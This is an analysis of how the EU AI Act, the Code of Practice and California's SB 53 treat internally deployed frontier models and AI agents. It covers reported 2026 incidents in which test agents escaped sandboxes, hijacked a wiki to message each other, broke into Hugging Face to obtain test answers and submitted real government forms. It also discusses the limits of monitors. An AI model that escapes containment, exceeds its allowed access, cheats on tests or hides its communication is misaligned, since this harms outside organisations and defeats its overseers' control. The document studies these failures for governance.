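Another sentence of recital 97, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote, may decide many cases. Under it, the duties on models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company would cite this sentence as an exemption, but it also supports Pistillo's view that the Act sometimes applies to internal use, because the exemption would otherwise be pointless. Designing a successor that the company plans to sell looks essential for providing a product, unless the company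 can show that its researchers would have designed it without the model.

### The research exemption

Even where one of these routes works, a company can try to rely on two research exclusions. Pistillo wrote in May 2026, before the Digital Omnibus, but Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* confirms that the consolidated July text still contains research exclusions.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model from the Act until its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Slaughter and May point out that this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Pistillo reads it as covering work *on* a model before anyone deploys it, but not work that the company then does *with* the model. His examples of work on a model are early experiments, the main training run and later fine-tuning, though he leaves open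 whether all of these stages qualify.

The California example is hard to fit into this distinction because the company is using one model to develop another. The better reading is that Article 2(8) exempts the successor until the company starts using it, but does not exempt the older model, which is already in use. The company could argue that everything the older model does is development of the successor and therefore exempt, but helping to build a new model does not make the older one a model under development again.

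Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company builds and deploys specifically for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exclusion continues after deployment, which could make it more valuable to a company, but Pistillo considers it narrow. A general model that also answers staff questions has more than one purpose, and under recital 25 any other system that a company may use for research remains subject to the Act. The recital also treats product-oriented research separately and exempts it only until deployment.

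The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo looks at REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which similarly distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. Under REACH, scientific research is done under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes developing products and scaling up production. Pistillo takes two criteria from REACH, scale and purpose.

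On these criteria, scientific AI research would include training "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a hidden objective, in order to study it. It would also include much work on reverse-engineering how models compute their answers. Work on using chips more efficiently, or on new training methods that fix weaknesses in current products, would count as product-oriented. The California company's project would fail the purpose criterion and probably the scale criterion too, since it uses a frontier model to build a more capable one.

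Pistillo acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. The Large Hadron Collider is clearly scientific but very large, and under the EU's data-protection regulation, scientific research is a broad category that includes technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a new learning method may start as basic science and become the foundation of the next commercial model.

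Article 2(6) refers to systems *or* models, which may create a larger loophole. Pistillo thinks the exclusion could apply if the company builds a system around its general model that does only scientific research, even though nobody developed the model specifically for science. Another chapter of the same commentary takes a different view. If Pistillo is right, the exclusion is much broader than he suggests elsewhere.

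Pistillo reconciles the provisions by distinguishing between a model's development and its use. The Act does not apply while the company is developing the model. It applies once staff start using the model as part of a system, unless the company built and uses it only for science. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* page, which summarises his earlier memorandum, describes this as a case that "can be made". That description is about right for systems but slightly overstates the case for models that a company keeps outside the Union.

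### When the company plans to sell the model

If a company will later sell its model in the Union, the model will certainly come under the Act, and the question is how long before the sale the duties begin. Pistillo warns against confusing this with the question of whether internal deployment brings a model under the Act at all.

Signatories of the Code of Practice must assess and mitigate systemic risks over the model's entire life, including development before release, and may not proceed at any stage if the risks are unacceptable. Their report to the AI Office must also describe how they have used the model so far, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

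If the California company plans to release its model in Europe after six months of internal use, these duties cover those six months. If it sells only the successor, the duties cover the successor's development, but the company does not have to submit a report on the older model that did much of the development work. The AI Office also learns most of this late, since the report is not due until the day of release. A company that has not decided whether to sell a model can argue that the duties do not yet apply to it.

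### How much AI research AI already does

The example is close to current practice. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at leading companies. Two of those companies have since published assessments of their own work.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure with three sets of measurements that the company wants to make public, which cover AI's share of the research, the oversight of agents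 and the use of computing power.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model judged how automated they were, so Anthropic's figure is partly Claude's assessment of its own usefulness.

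A month later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a more cautious conclusion about the company's own work, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some components are becoming automated, but humans remain involved.

The two reports agree that people are still needed, and their main findings are less contradictory than they look, because Anthropic measured AI's share of the work and Google measured speed. Suppose all research tasks take equally long and follow one another. If AI reduced the time for 26% of them to zero and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would take 74% as long:

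1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35

Research would then be about 1.35 times as fast. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people still have to supervise those tasks.

However, the difference in speed does seem real. METR examined Anthropic's work from August to October 2026, using internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to the website Globaia. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. Even so, the central estimate is hard to reconcile with Google's finding unless AI helps Anthropic's researchers much more than Google's.

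Google's position is not entirely clear either. On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design and train its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for AI that can do all of that work autonomously, which the company says does not exist yet. By the article's looser definition, recursive self-improvement is already under way at both companies.

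### California's SB 53

California has dealt with internal deployment much more directly. Senate Bill 53 of 2025 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models, as Pistillo notes. If the company in the example is large enough, it has this duty whether or not its staff in Dublin see the results. The duty also doesn't depend on whether a login counts as putting a system into service or whether a research paper counts as output.

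The California provision that Pistillo quotes requires the company to assess and manage risk, but not to obtain permission before using a model. It rightly covers the period when a model is used only inside the company. For that use, the company has a clear duty under California law and at best an arguable one under the AI Act.

### Why this matters most for superintelligence

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them. Rules that apply from the point of sale come early enough for most products. A toy, for example, cannot choke a child while it is still in the factory. But a sufficiently capable AI system could do serious harm before it is sold, and by mid-2026 agents still being tested had already broken into outside organisations.

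The danger grows if each model helps to build the next. A company could go through several generations internally, each better at AI research than the last and harder for people to check. It might not sell any of them, because a model that speeds up its research could be worth more as a secret advantage than as a product. In an interview that Pistillo cites, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, called the decision to let AI systems train themselves "the ultimate risk". If METR's central estimate is right, six months of internal use at Anthropic now produces roughly as much progress as a year did before.

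While a model is used only inside the company that built it, the company's own staff may be the only people who can check it, and they already rely heavily on other AI to do so. Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about one in every 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, IT之家 reports. Another monitor flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of them go to a human reviewer. This may be a sensible use of people's time today, but it works only as long as the monitors detect what is dangerous. A system much more capable than its monitors could cause harm that never appears in the transcripts people review.

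### The case for freedom of research

Regulators have good reasons to stay out of laboratories. Article 13 of the EU Charter protects the freedom of scientific research, and the EU's treaties commit it to a research area in which scientists and knowledge circulate freely. Researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, so a duty to assess every consequence in advance could prevent useful work. Small university groups would find the paperwork hardest to manage.

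To test whether training can remove a hidden objective, safety researchers first have to create a model that has one. Rules that treated every such model as a dangerous product could also make it harder to learn how to control the next generation of models. Pistillo adds that advanced AI might help solve some of science's hardest problems, perhaps through very large projects, and that the EU may want to encourage this.

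These arguments justify a research exemption, but not for everything that a company calls research. A small model that is deliberately given a flaw and run on an isolated computer poses little danger to anyone outside. Thousands of agents with access to a company's code and computing power are closer to a factory than to a laboratory experiment, even if all they produce is research. The most useful part of the comparison with chemicals law is therefore that law's requirement of controlled conditions, which under the official guidance means procedures that minimise or control people's exposure to the substance. A research exemption for AI could depend on similar containment. It would then cover large scientific projects as well as small ones, but a company could not escape its duties by calling the design of a more powerful model science.

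## The 2026 incidents in which test agents broke into outside organisations

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had reached the internet during testing and broken into other organisations' computers. One of the models had never been on sale, so the uncertainty about internal use now had practical consequences. The incidents were the first real test for the AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August.

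### From a German wiki to Hugging Face

One of the earliest incidents became public only after the July disclosures. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. They wrote roughly 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers found the posts. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents acted in ways their developer did not intend. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm.

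The July breach was more serious. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model at the time, and a powerful model that it had not released. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without any instruction from a person. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the agents fixated on a narrow testing goal and worked out that Hugging Face probably had the solutions.

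At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The company published further cases in October. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

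The agents at Hugging Face were cheating on a test, not seeking power as many people fear advanced AI will, but the Code of Practice still covers such behaviour. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI said "we got lucky this time" and called the breach a warning shot about two of the Code's four named risks, evidently loss of control and cyber offence.

### What Europe knew, and when

OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public about the Hugging Face breach. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, was still unhappy about how the news had reached Europe. "We learned of it from a corporate blog," he said, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

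Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI published its own account in a blog post on 21 July. OpenAI says that it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face disclosed it. If so, OpenAI could have notified the AI Office at most a few days before the blog post, and only after Hugging Face had noticed the attack. Benifei's complaint does not rule out that OpenAI notified the Office before publishing, because a company's report to the Office does not automatically reach members of Parliament.

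The wiki case went more slowly. OpenAI's leadership knew about it for weeks before the company said anything publicly, according to a Reuters report that The Next Web cites. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported in time.

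### One round of questions or two?

On 31 July, two days before the AI Office's new powers began, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). The first formal requests for information followed on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies worldwide (MLex, 2026) and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55 (Mätzler).

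The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In an interview reported on 12 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026)). Two days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both American companies over the hacks. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

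In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices, according to a report by Rapporteur that Uuk summarises. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

There were therefore probably two rounds of requests, a general one in August and a later one about the incidents. It is hard to tell which round the October reports describe. In speeches that month, Virkkunen described requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, which sounds like the August round. But Bloomberg also dates requests to October and says they concerned the breaches and any European victims, which is much closer to the questions reported in November. Most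 likely, the October news combined the August requests, whose recipients had just become known, with a follow-up that Rapporteur reported in detail only a month later.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not yet accused either company of a breach.

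### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires a provider of a model with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The provider must also inform national authorities where appropriate, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out.

Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

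- the death of a person or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- the infringement of obligations under Union law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This list includes only consequences, so it does not cover an agent that escapes its developer's control without doing damage, however worrying the escape. DLA Piper adds that many of the terms are vague or undefined.

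The wiki case fits the definition poorly. Nobody died, infrastructure kept running, and 18,000 posts on an abandoned website are hard to call serious harm to property. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a commentary from a training company, checks the case against the same list and finds no obvious match. He gives a plausible explanation for why OpenAI filed a report anyway. Under the Code of Practice, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and OpenAI had just called for common disclosure standards, so reading its own duty narrowly would have looked bad.

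The Hugging Face breach is a stronger case because the agents broke into a real company's internal systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Their view carries some weight in Brussels because Herbosch sits on the AI Office's scientific panel.

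A hypothetical case would support the second half of their conclusion. Suppose the same agents had escaped from the same sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, but its defences had held. OpenAI would have lost control of its agents to the same degree, and the regulator would have had just as much to learn, but none of the four consequences would have occurred. The AI Office's right to hear about the escape would then have depended on how good Hugging Face's security was.

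### The Code's deadlines

The Act does not say how many days "without undue delay" allows. The Code of Practice does. A signatory owes its initial report within a number of days that depends on what its model has caused:

| What the model has led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own parameters out of the company | 5 days |
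| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

After that, the company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

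The second row goes further than the Act, because Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches as such. This makes break-ins easier to classify as serious incidents for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the Code. A company that has not signed could more easily argue that a break-in counts only if it causes one of the harms listed in the Act.

The deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If OpenAI first realised this on 16 July, the day of Hugging Face's announcement, its five-day deadline fell on 21 July, the day it published its own account. But the agents had already been inside Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The deadline doesn't push companies to detect attacks sooner, and a company with poor monitoring will have fewer incidents to report than a careful one.

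The Code partly makes up for this with rules on "near misses", a term that does not appear in the Act. Hennis points out that signatories must consider near misses when identifying systemic risks. A near miss can also require a signatory to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. The Code lists monitoring public forums as one way to track a model's behaviour after release, and such monitoring might have uncovered the wiki much earlier. But a company can learn from a near miss without telling the AI Office about it at the time, so other companies may have to make the same mistake to learn from it.

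American law has a similar gap. California's SB 53 is much clearer than the AI Act about internal use, but Arnold and Llerena doubt that it obliged OpenAI to report the breach. California, New York and Illinois all use the same four categories of "critical safety incident", and three of them require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just used every available means to solve the task, and the increase in catastrophic risk would be even harder to establish. A state would need a detailed investigation to decide whether OpenAI had to send it even a brief summary of the incident.

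Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports on events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks, or show that safety measures failed. The Hugging Face breach meets all three criteria, and would have done so even if the attack had failed. Arnold and Llerena also want companies to report regularly on unreleased models. These requirements would produce many trivial reports, since agents constantly attempt small workarounds. To make this manageable, the proposal would keep most reports short, let companies combine and anonymise some of them, and let regulators adjust the criteria over time. The extra reporting seems worthwhile if it reveals an escape before somebody gets hurt.

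In October, the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and began to design a disclosure process, Hoefer reports. The official guidance published that month on preparing for incidents was voluntary. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

Data-protection law avoids part of the problem by requiring the organisation that holds the personal data to notify the authorities, normally within 72 hours of discovering a breach. HSF Kramer notes that the law's reporting duties apply even if the attacker is not human. A victim such as Hugging Face therefore has to report any breach likely to put people at risk, whether or not the AI company has noticed anything. The AI Act does not give the victims of an AI agent a reporting role.

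### Does the Act apply to a test that goes wrong?

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which excludes testing and development before a model reaches the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the German think tank cep, points out that the evaluation was internal and the affected model unreleased. Lawyers made the same objection in October when the AI Office's requests became known.

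Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the law would need updating if the exclusion went that far. In his view, the danger arises when the technology becomes available rather than when a company offers a model to the public. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

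Uuk's argument has some support in the text, because the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, in order to gather data. This describes a planned trial, whereas OpenAI had planned to keep its agents in a sandbox and nobody intended to test them on Hugging Face. A court could still decide that the exclusion covers testing only while it stays contained, since otherwise a company with a badly built sandbox would have fewer duties than one that arranged a careful public trial. That result is more sensible, but it requires a generous reading of the text.

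The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including tests like these, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess each incident individually. Lagodinsky replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. It is also hard to argue that a model has been placed on the market when its developer has not supplied it to anyone.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a more promising approach, treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. A provider with a systemic-risk model on the market must assess and mitigate risks from the model's development as well as its use. On this view, the Commission can use the break-in as evidence that the company failed to assess a risk it should have foreseen, without having to show that the break-in itself violated the Act. One warning had come a few months earlier, when METR reported that AI models "routinely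 attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena note. A company that gives such models a hacking test and removes their safeguards ought to consider that they might attack the test itself.

Whether this works depends on which model was responsible. If GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, was already on sale in the Union, OpenAI owed a risk assessment for it, and a test after its release did not take place "before" it reached the market. But OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. For that model alone, the company probably owed no assessment under the Act. The Commission could answer that OpenAI chose to run both models in the same evaluation, so any proper assessment of Sol had to cover what the two might do there. Anthropic's case also depends largely on which versions of Claude were involved and whether they were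 on the European market at the time.

Timing is a further problem, because the wiki takeover, the Hugging Face breach and the three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July all happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission could first impose fines. Both companies will probably argue that fines for these incidents would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it fined them for later conduct, such as a risk assessment that was still inadequate in September or an incomplete answer to its questions.

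### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office exercises the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which are in Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101:

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 88 | The Commission alone enforces the duties of model providers |
| 89 | The AI Office monitors compliance; companies that build on a model can complain to it |
| 90 | The scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk |
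| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information |
| 92 | The Commission can evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code |
| 93 | The Commission can request measures, from better safeguards to a recall |
| 94 | Providers have procedural rights, such as a chance to respond |
| 101 | The Commission can fine providers |

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the main enforcement powers as a sequence that starts with requests for documents. In early December 2026 the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic were still at that stage. If the replies are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the models. Under Article 93, it can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. Before requesting such measures, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue,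 in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

Lawyers disagree about how far these powers go. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep models off the European market and that its strongest power is to impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law-firm publication, lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the available measures, and *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) also includes market restrictions. Scannell is wrong about the text, because Article 93 allows the Commission to *request* that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall its model. But he has a point about how it works in practice, because a provider that refuses faces a fine under Article 101, but the AI Office cannot turn the model off itself. Scannell adds that a ban might achieve little if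 people could still find the model on the internet.

A recall is meaningless for the unreleased model that OpenAI held chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never put it on the market. The powers of access are similarly limited, since they apply to general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of these excludes models that a company uses only for research before release. The AI Office could ask OpenAI to withdraw Sol, but that would punish the company without affecting the more worrying model.

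A fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can impose a fine for an intentional or negligent breach of the duties, and also for giving incomplete or misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a requested measure. A company that argues successfully that its test was exempt can still be fined if it misleads the AI Office about a model that is on the market.

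### The people behind the powers

The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics. The European Commission has appointed them for renewable two-year terms. The panel includes Yoshua Bengio and researchers from organisations that test frontier models. On 9 October it held a special meeting about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI systems that improve themselves.

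Besides advising, the panel can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, naming a contact at the provider and giving the relevant facts and its reasons. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and request measures. It can also lead the Commission to designate the model as one with systemic risk. If a third of its members agree, the panel can seek information through one of its experts. These powers let Europe act on a danger before anyone is harmed, provided that the experts hear about it. The experts are not inside the companies, and the models they most need to know about may be ones that no outsider has used.

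Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. An engineer could use it to disclose an escape that harmed no one and that their company has no clear duty to report. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support the testing of models.

Its own staff is small for the task. The evaluation unit reportedly has 36 people. Some time before August, Virkkunen told a member of Parliament in a reply that the safety unit had over 40, out of more than 140 staff in the whole AI Office (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The two counts may refer to different dates or include different people. Even if all 40 worked on the August requests, each would have had to deal with most of one company's answers, on top of any evaluations and incident reports.

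In May, five members of Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. Before August, the Office and its outside evaluators had also struggled to access some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Office can now demand access to models on the market, but it still needs people who can find in a few weeks what the developer missed over many months. In November, an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, called for more capacity to verify what companies declare, because the most demanding duties rest largely on the companies' own statements.

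### The limits of acting afterwards

Hugging Face discovered the attack against it, and outside researchers discovered the wiki. Neither the developer nor the AI Office was the first to notice either incident. A system that depends on reports can't respond until someone sees that something is wrong, and these agents were not especially careful to hide, leaving thousands of posts on a public website.

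Acting after an incident still has advantages. Nobody in Brussels could have written a detailed rule in 2024 about agents that attack a website to find the answers to a test they are taking. Regulators can learn from incidents which precautions matter, and the AI Office did so. According to Constantin, Virkkunen said on 9 October that the requests included a question about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. If all 30 or so companies that received requests had to answer it, most of them had to examine their sandboxes because of someone else's failure. The prospect of a fine gives them another reason to do so. Aviation also became safer through reports of accidents and near misses.

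A plane crash has limited effects, and investigators can ground aircraft of the same type before the next flight. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, 136 days passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the news that a formal investigation was likely. Nothing in the Act stopped either company from running similar tests during that time, and neither had needed permission to run the first ones. Regulators can't solve the problem by discouraging such tests, because the Code itself calls for evaluations of models with as few safeguards as possible. Containment matters more as companies test for more dangerous abilities, but the Act sets no minimum standard for it.

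Days after the breach, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to throttle or shut down any model that cost $100 million or more to train. A shutdown requirement alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not know that it had anything to shut down. Developers would also need to monitor tests while they are running.

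Even that might be too late for a system more capable than its overseers. Hugging Face noticed the intruders, OpenAI recognised them as its own agents, and people brought the situation under control and reported on it. A superintelligent system trying to avoid discovery could go unnoticed, and then no reporting deadline would ever start.

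## An autonomous agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a logistics company in Lyon has 40 posts to fill. It buys a general-purpose AI agent, connects it to the company's email, its applicant database and the web, and tells it to fill the posts. About 5,000 people apply. The agent ranks them, looks some of them up online, sends rejections and invites the best to interviews. No recruiter reads an application before the agent has acted on it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) lists screening CVs, ranking candidates and drafting rejections among the typical actions of a recruitment agent.

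The AI Act has no special rules for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* says that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents, which are not a separate category, but it calls the Commission's views "only preliminary". Virkkunen said agents are covered "mainly" through their general-purpose elements, according to MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*. But Lagodinsky warned that the definition of an AI system might not capture what agents do autonomously, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*.

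That doubt seems weak for the Lyon agent. Under the Act, an AI system produces outputs, including decisions, that can influence "physical or virtual environments", and a rejection email does so. Nannini and colleagues conclude that agents meet every element of the definition. Since August 2026, the agent's provider has therefore had a duty to design it so that applicants who correspond with it know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

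### Whether a general agent is high-risk

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(2) if its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruiting and selecting people (point 4(a)). The seller of the Lyon agent advertises it for all kinds of office work and never mentions hiring.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would still treat this agent as high-risk. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not exclude them if the advertising contradicts it. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and adds that many providers openly promote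 their systems for recruitment.

The presumption is sensible, since otherwise providers could reduce their duties by describing their products vaguely, but it fits the Act's wording less well. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the "specific context and conditions of use", and a provider that promises help with everything has specified very little. The guidelines are still a draft, and the Court of Justice may read the Act differently. Classification was difficult even for simpler systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

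If the seller excludes recruitment in all its materials, the employer may become the provider. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) counts creating an agent to sift CVs as such a change. The employer could reply that it has not changed the agent's purpose and has only used it in a way the seller forbade, which the Act treats as misuse. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

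A logistics company would struggle with a provider's duties. It would have to run a risk-management system, examine the data for bias, write technical documentation and register the agent, all without having seen the agent's inner workings. The seller normally has to supply documentation and access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the seller has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. An employer that ignores that exclusion could therefore have all of a provider's duties and no right to the seller's help.

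The agent would still be high-risk if a recruiter approved its list, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. Article 6(3) exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, and the European Commission's examples include systems that only schedule interviews or acknowledge applications. But under the draft guidelines, an agent's linked actions are assessed as a whole if together they serve a high-risk purpose. The exemption also never applies to profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal traits such as reliability or likely performance at work, which includes ranking applicants on their suitability.

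### Three regulators for one agent

If one company makes both the agent and its underlying model, the AI Office supervises the agent under the new Article 75a. A French market regulator supervises the employer as the deployer. The CNIL, France's data-protection authority, supervises how the employer handles applicants' data.

If the employer replaced the company that made the model as the provider of the recruitment system, the French market regulator would probably take over supervision of the system as well. The two authorities would have to settle the argument about Article 25 before they knew which of them should supervise it.

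Both need staff who understand agents, and such people are expensive to hire. Gardhouse and colleagues report base salaries for senior technical staff of about $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. METR pays its research engineers $200,000 to $340,000.

### What human oversight requires

From December 2027, Article 14 will require the provider to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, guard against trusting it too readily, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar.

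Article 26 gives the employer its own duties:

- follow the instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the agent, and suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
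- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them or help make them.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that deployers do not have to implement the oversight measures that providers design. That reading is probably too narrow. The instructions for use must describe those measures, the employer, as deployer, must follow the instructions, and Article 26(3) is written on the assumption that deployers will implement the measures.

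The paper is right, though, that much depends on how the provider words its instructions. A recruiter told to "review results regularly" might comply by looking at a dashboard once a month, after hundreds of rejections. Technical standards should eventually make such instructions more precise, but according to the European Parliament's research service, by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

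Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent may keep notes on earlier applications and adjust its behaviour, a problem that better instructions would not solve. For example, it might notice that interviewers liked several graduates of one business school and start to favour that school. The system would then no longer rank people as it did when the provider assessed it, even though nobody had changed the software. A large enough change that the provider did not plan for may count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment. The paper concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently comply with the Act if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

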